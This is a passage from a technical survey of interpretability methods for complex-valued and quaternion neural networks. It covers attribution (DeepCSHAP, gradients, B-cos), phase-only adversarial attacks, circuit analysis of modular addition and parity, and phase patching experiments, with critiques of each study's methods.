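If Δz is the difference between the input and the baseline, its contribution is P·Δz + Q·conj(Δz), which is a widely linear expression. For a layer g followed by a layer f, substituting one such expression into the other gives

P = P_g·P_f + conj(Q_g)·Q_f

Q = Q_g·P_f + conj(P_g)·Q_f

with a sum over the units between the layers. When the final output is real, Q is the conjugate of P, so the algorithm only has to compute one of them. It needs a single backward pass, which takes milliseconds.

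Pooling layers needed a separate rule because complex max pooling usually keeps the number with the largest magnitude in each patch. Eilers and Jiang wrote an algorithm for these layers, and its running time grows with the square of the patch size.

### Taking the real part first

DeepCSHAP always adds the real part before the imaginary part, instead of averaging over both orders, and this choice can change the final scores.

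Suppose the inputs 3 and 4 enter a modReLU unit with weights 1 and i, so the unit receives 3 + 4i. With an offset of −1, it returns 2.4 + 3.2i, and the network outputs the real part, 2.4. If we start from a baseline of zero and add the input 3 first, the unit receives 3 and returns 2, so that input scores 2. Adding the input 4 raises the output to 2.4, so it scores 0.4. In the opposite order, the unit first receives 4i and returns 3i, whose real part is zero, so the input 4 scores 0 and the input 3 scores 2.4.

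Phase freedom lets us switch between these results without changing what the network computes. If we rotate the unit by 90°, it receives −4 + 3i, and the real part now comes from the second input. DeepCSHAP still takes the real part first, so the scores change from 2 and 0.4 to 2.4 and 0.

Averaging over both orders doesn't solve the problem in general. It would give 2.2 and 0.2, the exact Shapley values, in either version of the network, but about 1.7 and 0.7 if we rotated the unit by 45° instead. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it uses only the gradient of the whole network with respect to its inputs, which doesn't change when we rotate a hidden unit.

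For a split activation, the order makes no difference because the two parts never interact. One of the two networks that Eilers and Jiang tested used complex ReLU, so the order could matter only in its other nonlinear steps, such as pooling. The order is likely to matter more in networks that use modReLU.

### Tests on digits and radar images

That network had three blocks of complex convolutions followed by two ordinary layers. It classified handwritten digits with 88 per cent accuracy, which is low for this dataset. To test an explanation, Eilers and Jiang used the scores to find the pixels in an image of an 8 that contributed most to "8" over "3". They changed these pixels to zero, up to 20 per cent of the image, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards "3".

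DeepCSHAP caused the largest shift, followed by the versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients that added the real and imaginary parts. Magnitude scores did very poorly for every method except guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

The digit images are real-valued, so every pixel has an imaginary part of zero. A plain complex gradient still includes the rate of change with respect to the imaginary part, even though that part never varies in the data. The correct form of gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's imaginary part, so it contributes nothing to the attribution.

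The second test used 276,571 radar image patches with complex pixels. These images are so noisy that a person can't judge whether a heat map makes sense. Eilers and Jiang therefore gave a network two patches at once, showing different types of land cover such as forest and water, and trained it to classify both. It was right 93 per cent of the time. A correct explanation of the "forest" label would draw its scores from the forest patch.

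Eilers and Jiang divided the correct patch's total score by the total for both patches. With magnitude scores, the median ratios were about 0.5, so the wrong patch got about as much credit as the correct one. When they added the real and imaginary parts instead, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had median ratios of about 1. DeepCSHAP did best. With signed scores, the ratio can exceed 1 if the wrong patch counts against the answer.

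This measure favours signed scores. If the correct patch contributes 6 and the other contributes −2, the signed ratio is 6/4 = 1.5, but the ratio of the magnitudes is 6/8 = 0.75. The test also shows only whether a method finds the right patch, not whether it finds the right pixels within the patch or whether the network used the pixels' phases.

Eilers and Jiang also checked that the DeepCSHAP scores added up to the network's output. The average error was 0.0000098 on digits, where outputs averaged 39, and 0.0035 on radar images, where they averaged 129. But this check doesn't show whether the scores are assigned to the right inputs. In the modReLU example, scores of 2 and 0.4 pass the check, and so do scores of 2.4 and 0.

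Eilers and Jiang didn't compare DeepCSHAP with explanations of a real-valued network, because they couldn't have told whether a difference came from the explanation method or the network. Rewriting the same complex network with real numbers avoids this problem. They could have made an important comparison by running ordinary DeepSHAP on that version and adding the scores for the real and imaginary parts of each pixel.

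For linear layers and split activations, this would give the same result as DeepCSHAP, because m_R and m_I are the multipliers that DeepSHAP would compute for the real and imaginary parts. The methods can differ only in layers that mix the two parts nonlinearly. So the experiments show that DeepCSHAP beats several gradient methods, but they don't show that complex networks need their own version of DeepSHAP.

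### Changing phases to test their effect

Attribution scores are estimates, so it helps to check them by changing the input. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) did this in *Perturbing the Phase* with adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that make a network fail. They compared attacks that could change only phases, only magnitudes, or both.

All three attacks could move each complex number by at most a distance ε. For a phase attack on a number z, this allows a rotation of up to

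2·arcsin(ε/(2|z|))

If ε = 0.01, a number with magnitude 1 can turn by only about 0.6°, but one with magnitude 0.02 can turn by 29°. A number with magnitude 0.005 or less can turn to any angle. Phase attacks can therefore greatly change the phases of dim pixels while barely changing those of bright ones.

A magnitude attack uses one part of the product described earlier, the effect of scaling the magnitude, to determine whether to increase or decrease a number's magnitude. A phase attack usually uses the other part to determine which way to rotate the number, but it uses a different rule for numbers small enough to rotate freely.

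Eilers and colleagues tested real and complex versions of two image networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, on radar images and prostate MRI scans. Magnitude attacks were generally the weakest. Multi-step phase attacks did more damage than multi-step unrestricted attacks. On radar images, they reduced every network's score to zero at ε = 0.01 or above, which the unrestricted attacks did not do at any strength tested.

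This result is odd because an unrestricted attack can make any change a phase attack can, so the best possible unrestricted attack must be at least as strong. Eilers and colleagues suggest that limiting the search to phases made it easier to find a damaging change. The unrestricted attacks were therefore not the worst case, and we can't use the results to work out what share of a prediction depends on phase. The results do show that changing phases alone can make these networks fail.

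Real-valued networks were vulnerable too, so sensitivity to phase doesn't require complex arithmetic. In most comparisons, the complex version was more robust to unrestricted attacks. The main exception was ConvNeXt on prostate scans, where the real version was much more robust until Eilers and colleagues trained both versions on attacked images.

These attacks would make a good test of attribution methods. If a phase attack on a radar image changed the network's answer but not the method's map, the map would be missing a change that affected the answer. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

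### Newton-Puiseux analysis

*Newton-Puiseux Analysis for Interpretability and Calibration of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (Migus, 2025) instead studies the shape of the decision boundary near inputs that are hard for the network to classify. The boundary is where the scores for two classes are equal. The method approximates the difference between the scores with a polynomial and solves for the curves on which the polynomial is zero.

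Such curves can split into several branches. For example, near the origin, x² − y³ = 0 has the branches x = ±y^(3/2). Series with fractional powers like these are called Puiseux series. Migus uses the number of branches and the size of their coefficients to judge how easily a small change could alter the network's answer.

The main test used heartbeat recordings, each of which Migus compressed to two complex numbers. The network's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.087 to 0.034. In the paper's conclusion, Migus attributes this improvement to the number of branches. But in the description of the method, Migus attributes it to temperature scaling, which came before the branch analysis. Temperature scaling is a standard technique that divides all the scores by one fitted number, here about 1.63.

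The number of branches couldn't have helped much anyway, because it was two for all ten heartbeats examined. It was two mostly because Migus removed the constant and linear terms from each polynomial, and a polynomial that starts with quadratic terms almost always has two branches at the origin.

The polynomials also fitted the network poorly. They matched the network on which class scored higher only 49 to 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. One likely reason is that they contain powers of the two complex inputs but not of their conjugates. The difference between the scores is real, and a polynomial without conjugates can't be real everywhere unless it is constant. For example, it can't represent |z|², which is z·conj(z).

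Migus also used the coefficients to estimate how large a change to the input would alter the network's answer. For one heartbeat, the estimate was 0.014, but a change of 0.001 was enough. For another, the estimate was 0.006, but the answer stayed the same up to 0.02, the largest change tested. The estimates ranked the two heartbeats in the wrong order, as they did two artificial examples. The current method also works only for networks with one or two complex inputs. Directly testing small changes to the input would be simpler and more reliable.

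### Quaternion gradients

The order of multiplication affects even simple derivatives of quaternion functions. For real and complex numbers, a small change dx in x changes x² by 2x·dx. For quaternions,

d(x²) = dx·x + x·dx

and we can't combine the two terms unless x and dx commute. For example, if x = i and dx = 0.01j, the terms are −0.01k and 0.01k, which cancel. The usual rule would give 0.02k. Squaring i + 0.01j directly gives −1.0001, so the only change is the tiny second-order one.

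To define an ordinary derivative for quaternions, we could divide by the change h in the input on either side. Xu, Jahanchahi and colleagues (2014), in *Quaternion Derivatives*, explain that almost no functions have such a derivative. With division on the right, the ratio settles on one value everywhere only for functions of the form wq + c. With division on the left, it does so only for qw + c. Even q² fails, because dividing on the right gives approximately

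q + h·q·h⁻¹

The second term is q with its imaginary part rotated by an amount that depends on the direction of h.

The HR calculus avoids this problem by starting from the four real rates of change, as the Wirtinger derivatives do with two. In the form that Mandic, Talebi and colleagues (2023), in *The HR-Calculus*, present, the derivative with respect to the conjugate is

∂f/∂conj(q) = ¼(∂f/∂q₀ + i·∂f/∂q₁ + j·∂f/∂q₂ + k·∂f/∂q₃)

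and it points in the direction in which the function changes fastest.

Combining a complex number with its conjugate recovers both its real and imaginary parts, but combining a quaternion q with its conjugate doesn't separate the three imaginary parts. The HR calculus therefore uses q and three copies of it, each with the signs of two imaginary parts flipped. For example, −i·q·i flips the signs of the j and k parts. The average of q and its three copies is the real part, and similar combinations give the other three parts.

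The usual product rule doesn't hold for quaternion derivatives, because moving a derivative past a quaternion-valued function rotates the imaginary axes by an amount that depends on the function. Xu and colleagues derived a corrected rule that includes this rotation. It reduces to the usual rule when one of the two functions is real-valued. They also showed that the derivative of a real-valued function is the same whether we write the imaginary units on the left or the right.

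This is good news for attribution, because the score for a class is a real number. If G is four times the derivative above, gradient times input for a quaternion is

Re(conj(G)·q)

As with a linear probe, the order of the factors doesn't matter. The score also stays the same if we multiply a hidden unit on the left by a quaternion p of length one and undo this in the next layer, because conj(p·G)·p·q = conj(G)·q. Standard software can compute the score from the real rewriting without quaternion calculus.

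The order of multiplication matters when measuring how the output responds to a rotation. Suppose the output is the j part of q, and q = i. Gradient times input is zero. Multiplying q from the left by 1 + 0.01k, approximately a small rotation, gives i + 0.01j and raises the output by 0.01. Multiplying from the right gives i − 0.01j and lowers the output by the same amount. A map of sensitivity to rotation would have to specify the side, and it would need three numbers per quaternion instead of the one needed for a complex phase.

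### Grad-CAM and PHB-cos networks

Lopez and colleagues cite earlier papers that used Grad-CAM on networks with learned multiplication rules but showed only a handful of examples. A late layer of an image network contains many small maps of where different features occur. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient for that feature, adds the results, and keeps the positive values as a heat map.

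In a quaternion layer, Grad-CAM treats the four parts of each unit as separate maps. Weighting each map by its average gradient and adding them gives Re(conj(Ḡ)·q) at each position, where q is the unit's value and Ḡ is its average gradient. Like gradient times input, this sum doesn't change when we rotate the unit and undo the rotation in the next layer. Grad-CAM should therefore give the same map before and after the change, though the map won't show how the network used the four parts.

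Another option is to build networks that need no separate attribution method. *EMWaveNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a complex-valued radar classifier that treats an image as a wave. Its layers adjust the wave's magnitude and phase as it travels, so every learned parameter has a physical meaning.

Lopez and colleagues adapted a more general design, the B-cos network, to learned multiplication rules, and called the result PHB-cos. An ordinary layer multiplies each row of weights w by the input h. A B-cos layer scales w to length one and then multiplies the result by the size of the cosine of the angle between w and h (raised to a power, which is one in these experiments):

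output = (w·h)·|cos(w, h)|

The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the data. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 0), then w·h = 1.2 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. If h has the same length but points along w, the output is 2.

For any given input, the cosine is a number, so we can multiply it into the weights. In the first example, the layer acts like an ordinary row of weights (0.36, 0.48), which also gives 0.72. Doing this for every layer and multiplying the matrices reduces the network to one matrix. Each row contains the weights for one class, and multiplying them by the pixels gives contributions that add up to the class score. This matrix reproduces the network's output exactly, but it is different for each input.

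However, the single matrix doesn't preserve quaternion structure. In the quaternion version, each of the four parts of an output has its own row of weights and therefore its own cosine. Scaling the four rows by different amounts breaks the pattern of the Hamilton product. The matrix can show which pixels mattered, but not whether the network applied a rotation.

Lopez and colleagues trained versions of DenseNet121, a standard image network, on two datasets. Imagenette contains ten types of everyday object, and Kvasir contains images of the digestive tract. In the table, n is the number of parts in the learned multiplication rule.

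| Network | Parameters | Imagenette accuracy (%) | Kvasir accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, ordinary | 5.7M | 94.06 | 90.75 |
| Quaternion, ordinary | 1.8M | 93.86 | 88.13 |
| Learned rule, n = 3, ordinary | 2.5M | 94.52 | 90.63 |
| Real, B-cos | 11.3M | 92.94 | 87.38 |
| Quaternion, B-cos | 2.7M | 92.41 | 84.38 |
| Learned rule, n = 3, B-cos | 3.8M | 92.99 | 87.75 |
| Learned rule, n = 6, B-cos | 1.6M | 93.15 | 83.75 |

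Switching to B-cos layers lowered scores by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points on Imagenette and 3 to 4 on Kvasir. The B-cos network with n = 3 matched the real-valued B-cos network while using a third as many parameters. The version with n = 6 was even smaller and did slightly better on Imagenette, but fell 3.6 points behind the real-valued one on Kvasir. Lopez and colleagues think it was too small for the harder task.

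The test of the explanations used 500 grids, each containing four images from different classes. It measured how much of the positive score in an explanation of one class fell on that class's image. The network's own explanations did much better than those from Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs.

This test covered only the n = 6 network and used grids of images that the network had classified correctly and with the highest confidence. The result suggests that B-cos explanations still work with a learned multiplication rule. It doesn't show whether they work better or worse than in a real-valued B-cos network, or whether they would work as well on images that are harder for the network to classify.

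Lopez and colleagues also found that networks with learned rules seemed to respond to the area around an object as well as to the object itself. For example, neurons that detected trucks in the real-valued network responded mainly to the tyres, while those in the learned-rule networks also responded to the body. A separate explanation method, applied to another pair of networks, highlighted the space around church roofs in the learned-rule network and the roofs themselves in the real-valued one.

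This evidence comes from selected neurons, with three images for each, and Lopez and colleagues didn't measure how often the pattern occurred. The quaternion network, which has the most definite multiplication rule of the group, behaved more like the real-valued network, so hypercomplex multiplication may not cause the pattern. The learned-rule networks also differed in size from the real-valued one. A better test would use images with outlined objects, measure how much of the score falls just outside each outline, and compare networks with the same number of parameters.

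## Tracing circuits that compute with phase

Attribution shows which inputs or units mattered for an output. Circuit analysis is meant to explain how they worked together to produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuit analysis as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and revise it if it fails.

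### Splitting a complex transformer into paths

The layers of a transformer share a running total called the residual stream. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes it as a communication channel in which attention heads read from and write to particular subspaces. Because each layer only adds to the stream, we can multiply out the sums and write the output as a total over separate paths. In a model with a single attention layer and nothing else, the scores for the next token after position m are

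scores(m) = W_U·W_E·t_m + Σ A(m, n)·W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E·t_n

Here t_n records which token is at position n, W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns vectors into scores. The sum runs over all heads and positions. Each head has its own value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O, and A(m, n) is the weight it gives to position n. The first term is the direct path from input to output, and every other term is a path through one head. For fixed attention weights, each path is a product of matrices. Multiplying them gives a table of how much each input token raises or lowers each output token's score.

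This also works with complex matrices, because a product of complex matrices is another complex matrix.

The attention scores survive the split too. If x_m and x_n are the vectors at two positions, a complex head computes

s = Re(x_m†·M·x_n), where M = W_Q†·W_K

The symbol † means swapping rows and columns and conjugating every entry. If M_r and M_i are the real and imaginary parts of M, and each complex vector is written as its real parts followed by its imaginary parts, then applying the real matrix [M_r, −M_i; M_i, M_r] to x_n and taking an ordinary dot product with x_m gives the same score. For example, if a head has one component and M = i, then x_m = 1 and x_n = −i give a score of Re(i·(−i)) = 1. In real form, the matrix [0, −1; 1, 0] turns (0, −1) into (1, 0), whose dot product with (1, 0) is also 1. For given magnitudes, this head's score is highest when the phase of x_n is a quarter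 turn behind that of x_m.

Working with paths also removes some of the phase freedom. If we rotate one component of a head's values and undo the rotation in W_O, both W_V and W_O change, but the product W_O·W_V doesn't. Similarly, M doesn't change when we rotate a query component and its key component together.

In iFairy, whose layers conjugate their inputs, we also have to count conjugations along each path. Two in a row cancel:

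W_O·conj(W_V·conj(x)) = W_O·conj(W_V)·x

A path through two such layers therefore preserves the direction of a phase shift, and a path through an odd number reverses it.

### Singular values that come in pairs

The matrix for a path can have thousands of rows, so researchers often break it down further. A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term takes the input's component along one direction v, scales it by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses these directions as the units of circuit analysis. It treats attention heads and feed-forward layers as sums of perpendicular parts, and learns a mask that keeps only the few directions needed to reproduce a behaviour.

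This method has a problem with the real form of a complex matrix, because every singular value appears twice. The complex decomposition is W = U·S·V†, with the singular values on the diagonal of S. Rewriting each factor in real numbers gives a valid real decomposition, but its middle factor has two copies of S on the diagonal.

The weight 3 + 4i is the simplest case. Its real matrix, [3, −4; 4, 3], stretches every vector by a factor of 5, so both singular values are 5. For example, it sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) to (−1.4, 4.8), which both have length 5. Any two perpendicular directions can therefore serve as the right singular vectors, and rounding errors or implementation details decide which pair the software returns.

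A mask could then keep one direction from a pair and drop the other. The part it keeps is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the activation and an arbitrary axis, so the same feature would look essential at some phases and irrelevant at others.

A complex decomposition fixes this. As long as a singular value differs from all the others, its u and v are settled up to one shared phase, which cancels in the term they form:

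(e^(iα)·u)·(e^(iα)·v)† = u·v†

Each plane and the changes in phase within it are then well defined. Someone with only real-valued software can find the same planes by grouping equal singular values and masking each pair as a unit.

### Addition on a circle

The best evidence that researchers can reverse-engineer a computation that uses phases comes from a real-valued network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

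By then, it was placing the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and feed-forward layers combine these using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

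In complex form, both identities become a single multiplication:

e^(iwa)·e^(iwb) = e^(iw(a+b))

The score for c is the real part of this product times conj(e^(iwc)).

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. With w = 30°, 9 is an arrow at 270° and 5 is an arrow at 150°. Their product is at 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The score for 2 is 1, but the scores for 1 and 3 are almost as high, at 0.87. A second circle with w = 150° also gives 2 a score of 1, but its scores for 1 and 3 are −0.87. When we add the scores from the two circles, the total for 2 is 2, and no other answer has a total above 1.

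The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Each key frequency has a cosine and a sine direction in the feed-forward layer's activations, for a total of ten directions. The table shows the effect of keeping or removing these directions.

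| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the feed-forward activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. With only the parts included in the explanation, it did slightly better than the original network. Few explanations of neural networks have passed a test this strict, though the task is tiny and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

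Larger models seem to use related methods. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) as causal evidence that pretrained language models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating the helix.

A complex network wouldn't automatically do this addition in one step, because that requires multiplying two activations by each other, and its ordinary layers multiply activations by fixed weights. Some designs have a layer for this. Yıldırım's image classifier PRISM2D, for example, has a gate that multiplies two complex activations, which adds their phases.

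### One algorithm or several

Later researchers found that some networks solve the same task with a different circuit. The method above became known as the "clock". The alternative, the "pizza", averages the two arrows instead of multiplying them:

½(e^(iwa) + e^(iwb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2)·e^(iw(a+b)/2)

The average points at half the required angle, or in the opposite direction when the cosine is negative. Its magnitude depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to the answer, so later layers have to correct for both.

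McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both circuits are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron is active for a group of answers close together on the circle for its frequency. Groups from different frequencies overlap at the correct answer.

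They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (113 in the earlier example). The trained transformers and simpler feed-forward networks matched this prediction well, except for feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, where the number of frequencies was about half the modulus.

The proofs assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. This is roughly true of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where 433 of the 512 neurons each had over 85 per cent of their variation explained by a single frequency.

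The shared algorithm is quite abstract, though, so someone testing a circuit still needs to know whether it is a clock or a pizza. Rotating the combined arrow by w should raise a clock's answer by 1 but a pizza's by 2, because the pizza's arrow turns only w/2 each time the answer rises by 1.

### Parity as half turns

Parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) gives an even simpler circuit. Lahoti and colleagues write the update as

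h_t = R(πx_t)·h_(t−1)

where x_t is the current input and R(πx_t) rotates the state by half a turn if the input is 1 and leaves it alone if the input is 0. In complex form, it multiplies the state by e^(iπx_t). The table follows the input 1, 0, 1, 1, starting from h = 1.

| Input | Rotation | Accumulated angle | State | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 180° | −1 | Odd |
| 0 | 0° | 180° | −1 | Odd |
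| 1 | 180° | 360° | 1 | Even |
| 1 | 180° | 540° | −1 | Odd |

The accumulated angle is 540°, or one and a half turns, so the state points left and the answer is "odd". The starting state can have any phase, because only the change from the start matters. But its magnitude can't be zero, because rotating zero does nothing. A full account of the circuit therefore has to include whatever writes the starting state.

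Parity doesn't require complex numbers, because a half turn is just multiplication by −1. Counting in threes is a better test. If each 1 adds a rotation of 120°, the same input ends at 360°, which correctly shows that the number of 1s is a multiple of three. No single real multiplier can do this, because the only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself.

Li and Lu (2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, trained small networks on both tasks with strings of 16 symbols, then tested them on strings of 64. A complex-valued recurrent network scored 99.5 per cent on parity and 100 per cent on counting in threes. A real-valued recurrent network scored 100 per cent on both with about a quarter as many parameters. The real-valued network might rotate pairs of coordinates or switch between a few fixed states, so high accuracy isn't evidence of a rotation circuit.

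Even networks with the same design may not learn the same circuit. Li and Lu's own model keeps every complex number in its state at magnitude one. All five training runs solved parity at the training length, but on the longer strings one run was perfect and the other four were correct about 73 per cent of the time.

We could check for the circuit in a trained network by measuring the rotation for each symbol, which should be close to 0° for a 0 and 180° for a 1. We could then rotate the state by 180° partway through a string, which should flip every later answer. We could also use the measured angle to predict when the network will fail. If the network has learned 178° instead of 180°, the state drifts by 2° with every 1, so errors should start after about 45 of them, when the state is off by 90°.

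In Mamba-3, we would have to read these angles from the running rotation, which the stored state leaves out.

### A memory made of phases

*Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Kumar, 2026) studied a system that stores facts as phases. Each fact has three parts, such as "Marie Curie, nationality, Poland". Kumar represented each entity and relation by a learned list of 512 complex numbers of magnitude one. For each fact, the system multiplies the three lists component by component, which adds their phases. The memory M is the sum of these products over all 272,115 facts.

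To find Marie Curie's nationality, we multiply M by the conjugates of the lists for "Marie Curie" and "nationality". This cancels their phases and leaves "Poland", plus interference from every other fact. A cleanup step compares the result with all known entities, averages them with softmax weights, and resets every magnitude to one.

The memory ranked the correct answer first 26 per cent of the time on single facts. Kumar then asked questions that chain two facts, such as a person's nationality and the regions in that country. Accuracy was 0.003 per cent, below the 0.007 per cent expected by chance. A real-valued version of the memory was only slightly better, at 0.017 per cent.

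Kumar used two measures of phase to compare the result of the second step with the correct answer. The first, the average cosine of their phase differences, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated lists. It was −0.009, compared with 0.005 for a random entity. The second, the average size of the phase difference, was 1.59 radians, or about 91°. Unrelated phases would give 90°, so the result contained essentially no information about the answer. Kumar could not have seen this from the magnitudes, because the cleanup step sets them all to one.

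The first step mostly worked, ranking a correct intermediate entity first 78 per cent of the time. But even when the intermediate entity was valid, the final answer was right only 0.07 per cent of the time. Kumar then asked for the second fact on its own, using the true intermediate entity, and accuracy was 12.6 per cent, about half the usual figure. Kumar concludes that the memory is overloaded. The facts that link chains share entities and relations with many other facts, so interference affects them most.

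Overloading can explain a drop from 26 to 12.6 per cent, but not the further drop to 0.07. With the right intermediate entity, the second step of a chain is the same calculation as asking for the second fact on its own, so it should give the same result. The difference must come from the choice of questions, the scoring or the intermediate entities. An intermediate entity counted as valid if it was correctly linked to the starting entity, even if it didn't lead to the expected answer. Running both tests on the same facts with the same scoring would settle this.

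Kumar also proved that cleaning up a rotated list can give a different result from rotating a cleaned-up list. In Kumar's example, the only two entities are single arrows at 0° and 120°, and the query is at about 6°. Cleaning up the query and then rotating it by 60° gives 60°, but rotating it before cleaning it up gives 95°. The rotation moves the query but not the stored entities, so it changes which entity is closest. If the entities rotated too, the order would make no difference, just as Hioki's attention layers preserve a rotation applied to all their inputs.

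### Patching magnitude and phase

Replacing a part's activation with the one from another input is known as patching. With complex activations, we can patch the magnitude and the phase separately. If a unit's activation is z_A on input A and z_B on input B, the options are

Patch the magnitude: |z_B|·z_A/|z_A|

Patch the phase: |z_A|·z_B/|z_B|

Rotate everything, as a control: e^(iα)·z_A, with the same α for every unit

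For z_A = 3 − 4i and z_B = 2i, patching the magnitude gives 1.2 − 1.6i and patching the phase gives 5i. The control with α = 90° gives 4 + 3i.

Both patches are compatible with phase freedom. If we rotate a unit's incoming weights, z_A, z_B and the patched value all rotate by the same angle, and the next layer undoes the rotation. But the effect of setting a phase to a fixed value such as 0° depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights we use.

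Yıldırım patched phases between images in PRISM2D, a network with about 7 million parameters that sorts photographs into 100 classes with about 78 per cent accuracy. After a swap at the third layer or later, the network predicted the class of the image that supplied the phases about 76 per cent of the time, and that of the image that supplied the magnitudes less than 1 per cent of the time. Randomising all the phases cut accuracy to about 2 per cent, but replacing each image's magnitudes with the average over a batch of images hardly changed accuracy.

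PRISM2D was built to preserve phases, but the result also appears in real-valued networks, where the counterpart of phase is the sign. In 75 per cent of cases, GFNet, a real-valued network of about the same size and accuracy, followed the image that supplied the signs. A standard vision transformer did so in 91 per cent of cases.

Much of this pattern may come from geometry. Yıldırım showed that the patched activation's cosine similarity with the activation that supplied its phases equals the cosine similarity between the magnitudes of the two source activations. Because magnitudes are never negative, this similarity can be high even when the sources are unrelated. It averages π/4, or about 0.79, for unrelated activations with normally distributed complex entries, while the similarity with the activation that supplied the magnitudes is about zero. In the trained networks, Yıldırım measured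 similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 with the activation that supplied the phases.

The experiment shows that later layers depend on the phases. But the changed predictions, which Yıldırım treats as the real evidence, don't establish that training gave phase a special role, because a linear readout would usually give the same prediction as the closer activation anyway. To test for a special role, we could add noise to the second image's activation until it is equally similar to the original, and see whether the network still recognises the image as often.

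Yıldırım and Yücedağ (2025), in *Language as a Wave Phenomenon*, ran similar tests on a language model that fills in missing words. The model has about 33 million parameters, with complex layers followed by one ordinary transformer layer. In a version that uses complex ReLU, scrambling the phases at any one complex layer made performance 72 to 205 times worse, while scrambling the magnitudes made it only 1.1 times worse. But scrambling the phases also changes the activation more. It leaves almost no similarity to the original, while scrambling the magnitudes typically leaves a similarity of about 0.79. A fairer comparison would be to turn every phase by 38°, randomly clockwise or anticlockwise, which also leaves a similarity of 0.79.

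Depending heavily on phase also didn't make the model much better. Its perplexity was 5.80, and a real-valued version of the design reached 6.15.

Neither study rotated all the phases together, a control that matters because a phase patch changes both the relative phases of the units and their overall orientation. If patching the phases changes the answer but rotating them all together doesn't, the network is using relative phases. If both change the answer, the network may depend on fixed axes. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* points out that a whole network isn't automatically invariant to an overall rotation, even though a complex convolution passes one through intact. It also found that training a radio-signal classifier on randomly rotated signals only partly restored performance.

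Patching phase may also mislead when a unit's magnitude is small. Eilers and colleagues note that the phase of complex input data is especially noisy where the signal is weak. If the same is true of activations, patching the phase of an activation of magnitude 0.01 onto one of magnitude 5 would turn noise into a strong signal. Patching only units whose magnitudes are well above zero on both inputs would avoid this.

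There seems to be no published circuit analysis of a complex-valued language model. Yıldırım and Yücedağ come closest, but they say they did not trace the computation to particular components or work out the algorithm. The next step would be to patch phases along one path at a time, such as the path from a single attention head's output to a single later layer's input.

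## Tracing circuits when the order of multiplication matters

Non-commutative multiplication does not rule out circuit analysis, because researchers already multiply the matrices along a path in the order the network applies them, and they can do the same with quaternion matrices.

For a single real or complex unit with activation a and outgoing weight w, w·a = a·w. We can therefore work out what a path does to an activation of 1 and multiply the result by a, on either side, to get the effect of any other activation. Quaternion multiplication depends on order, so for a quaternion unit we have to keep track of which side a belongs on.

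### Testing components in both orders

Suppose two components act on the same quaternion unit, whose value is 1. One multiplies it on the left by i and the other by j. The result is j·i = −k if the i component acts first, and i·j = k if the j component acts first.

Measuring each component alone doesn't reveal this difference. If we switch off the j component, so that it multiplies by 1, the unit ends at i. If we switch off the i component, it ends at j. Both results are the same whichever component comes first. With real or complex multipliers, two such measurements would be enough to predict the joint effect. For example, components that multiply by 2 and by 3i give 6i together in either order. With quaternions, we also have to run both components together in each order.

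Small interventions can also fail to reveal the effect of order. If the multipliers are 1 + 0.1i and 1 + 0.1j, their product is 1 + 0.1i + 0.1j plus or minus 0.01k, depending on the order. The 0.01k term is a tenth the size of either component's own effect, so noise could easily hide it.

Many pairs of components don't need this test. Two attention heads in the same layer add their outputs, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Order also doesn't matter for components that multiply from opposite sides, because i·(x·j) = (i·x)·j. But 100 components that multiply one after another from the same side still make 4,950 pairs, each with two possible orders.

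The swap also makes sense only if both components read from and write to the same unit, as they can in a residual stream or a recurrent state. Ordinary hidden layers with phase-preserving activations each have their own arbitrary rotations, so swapping weights between two such layers could give almost any result, depending on those rotations.

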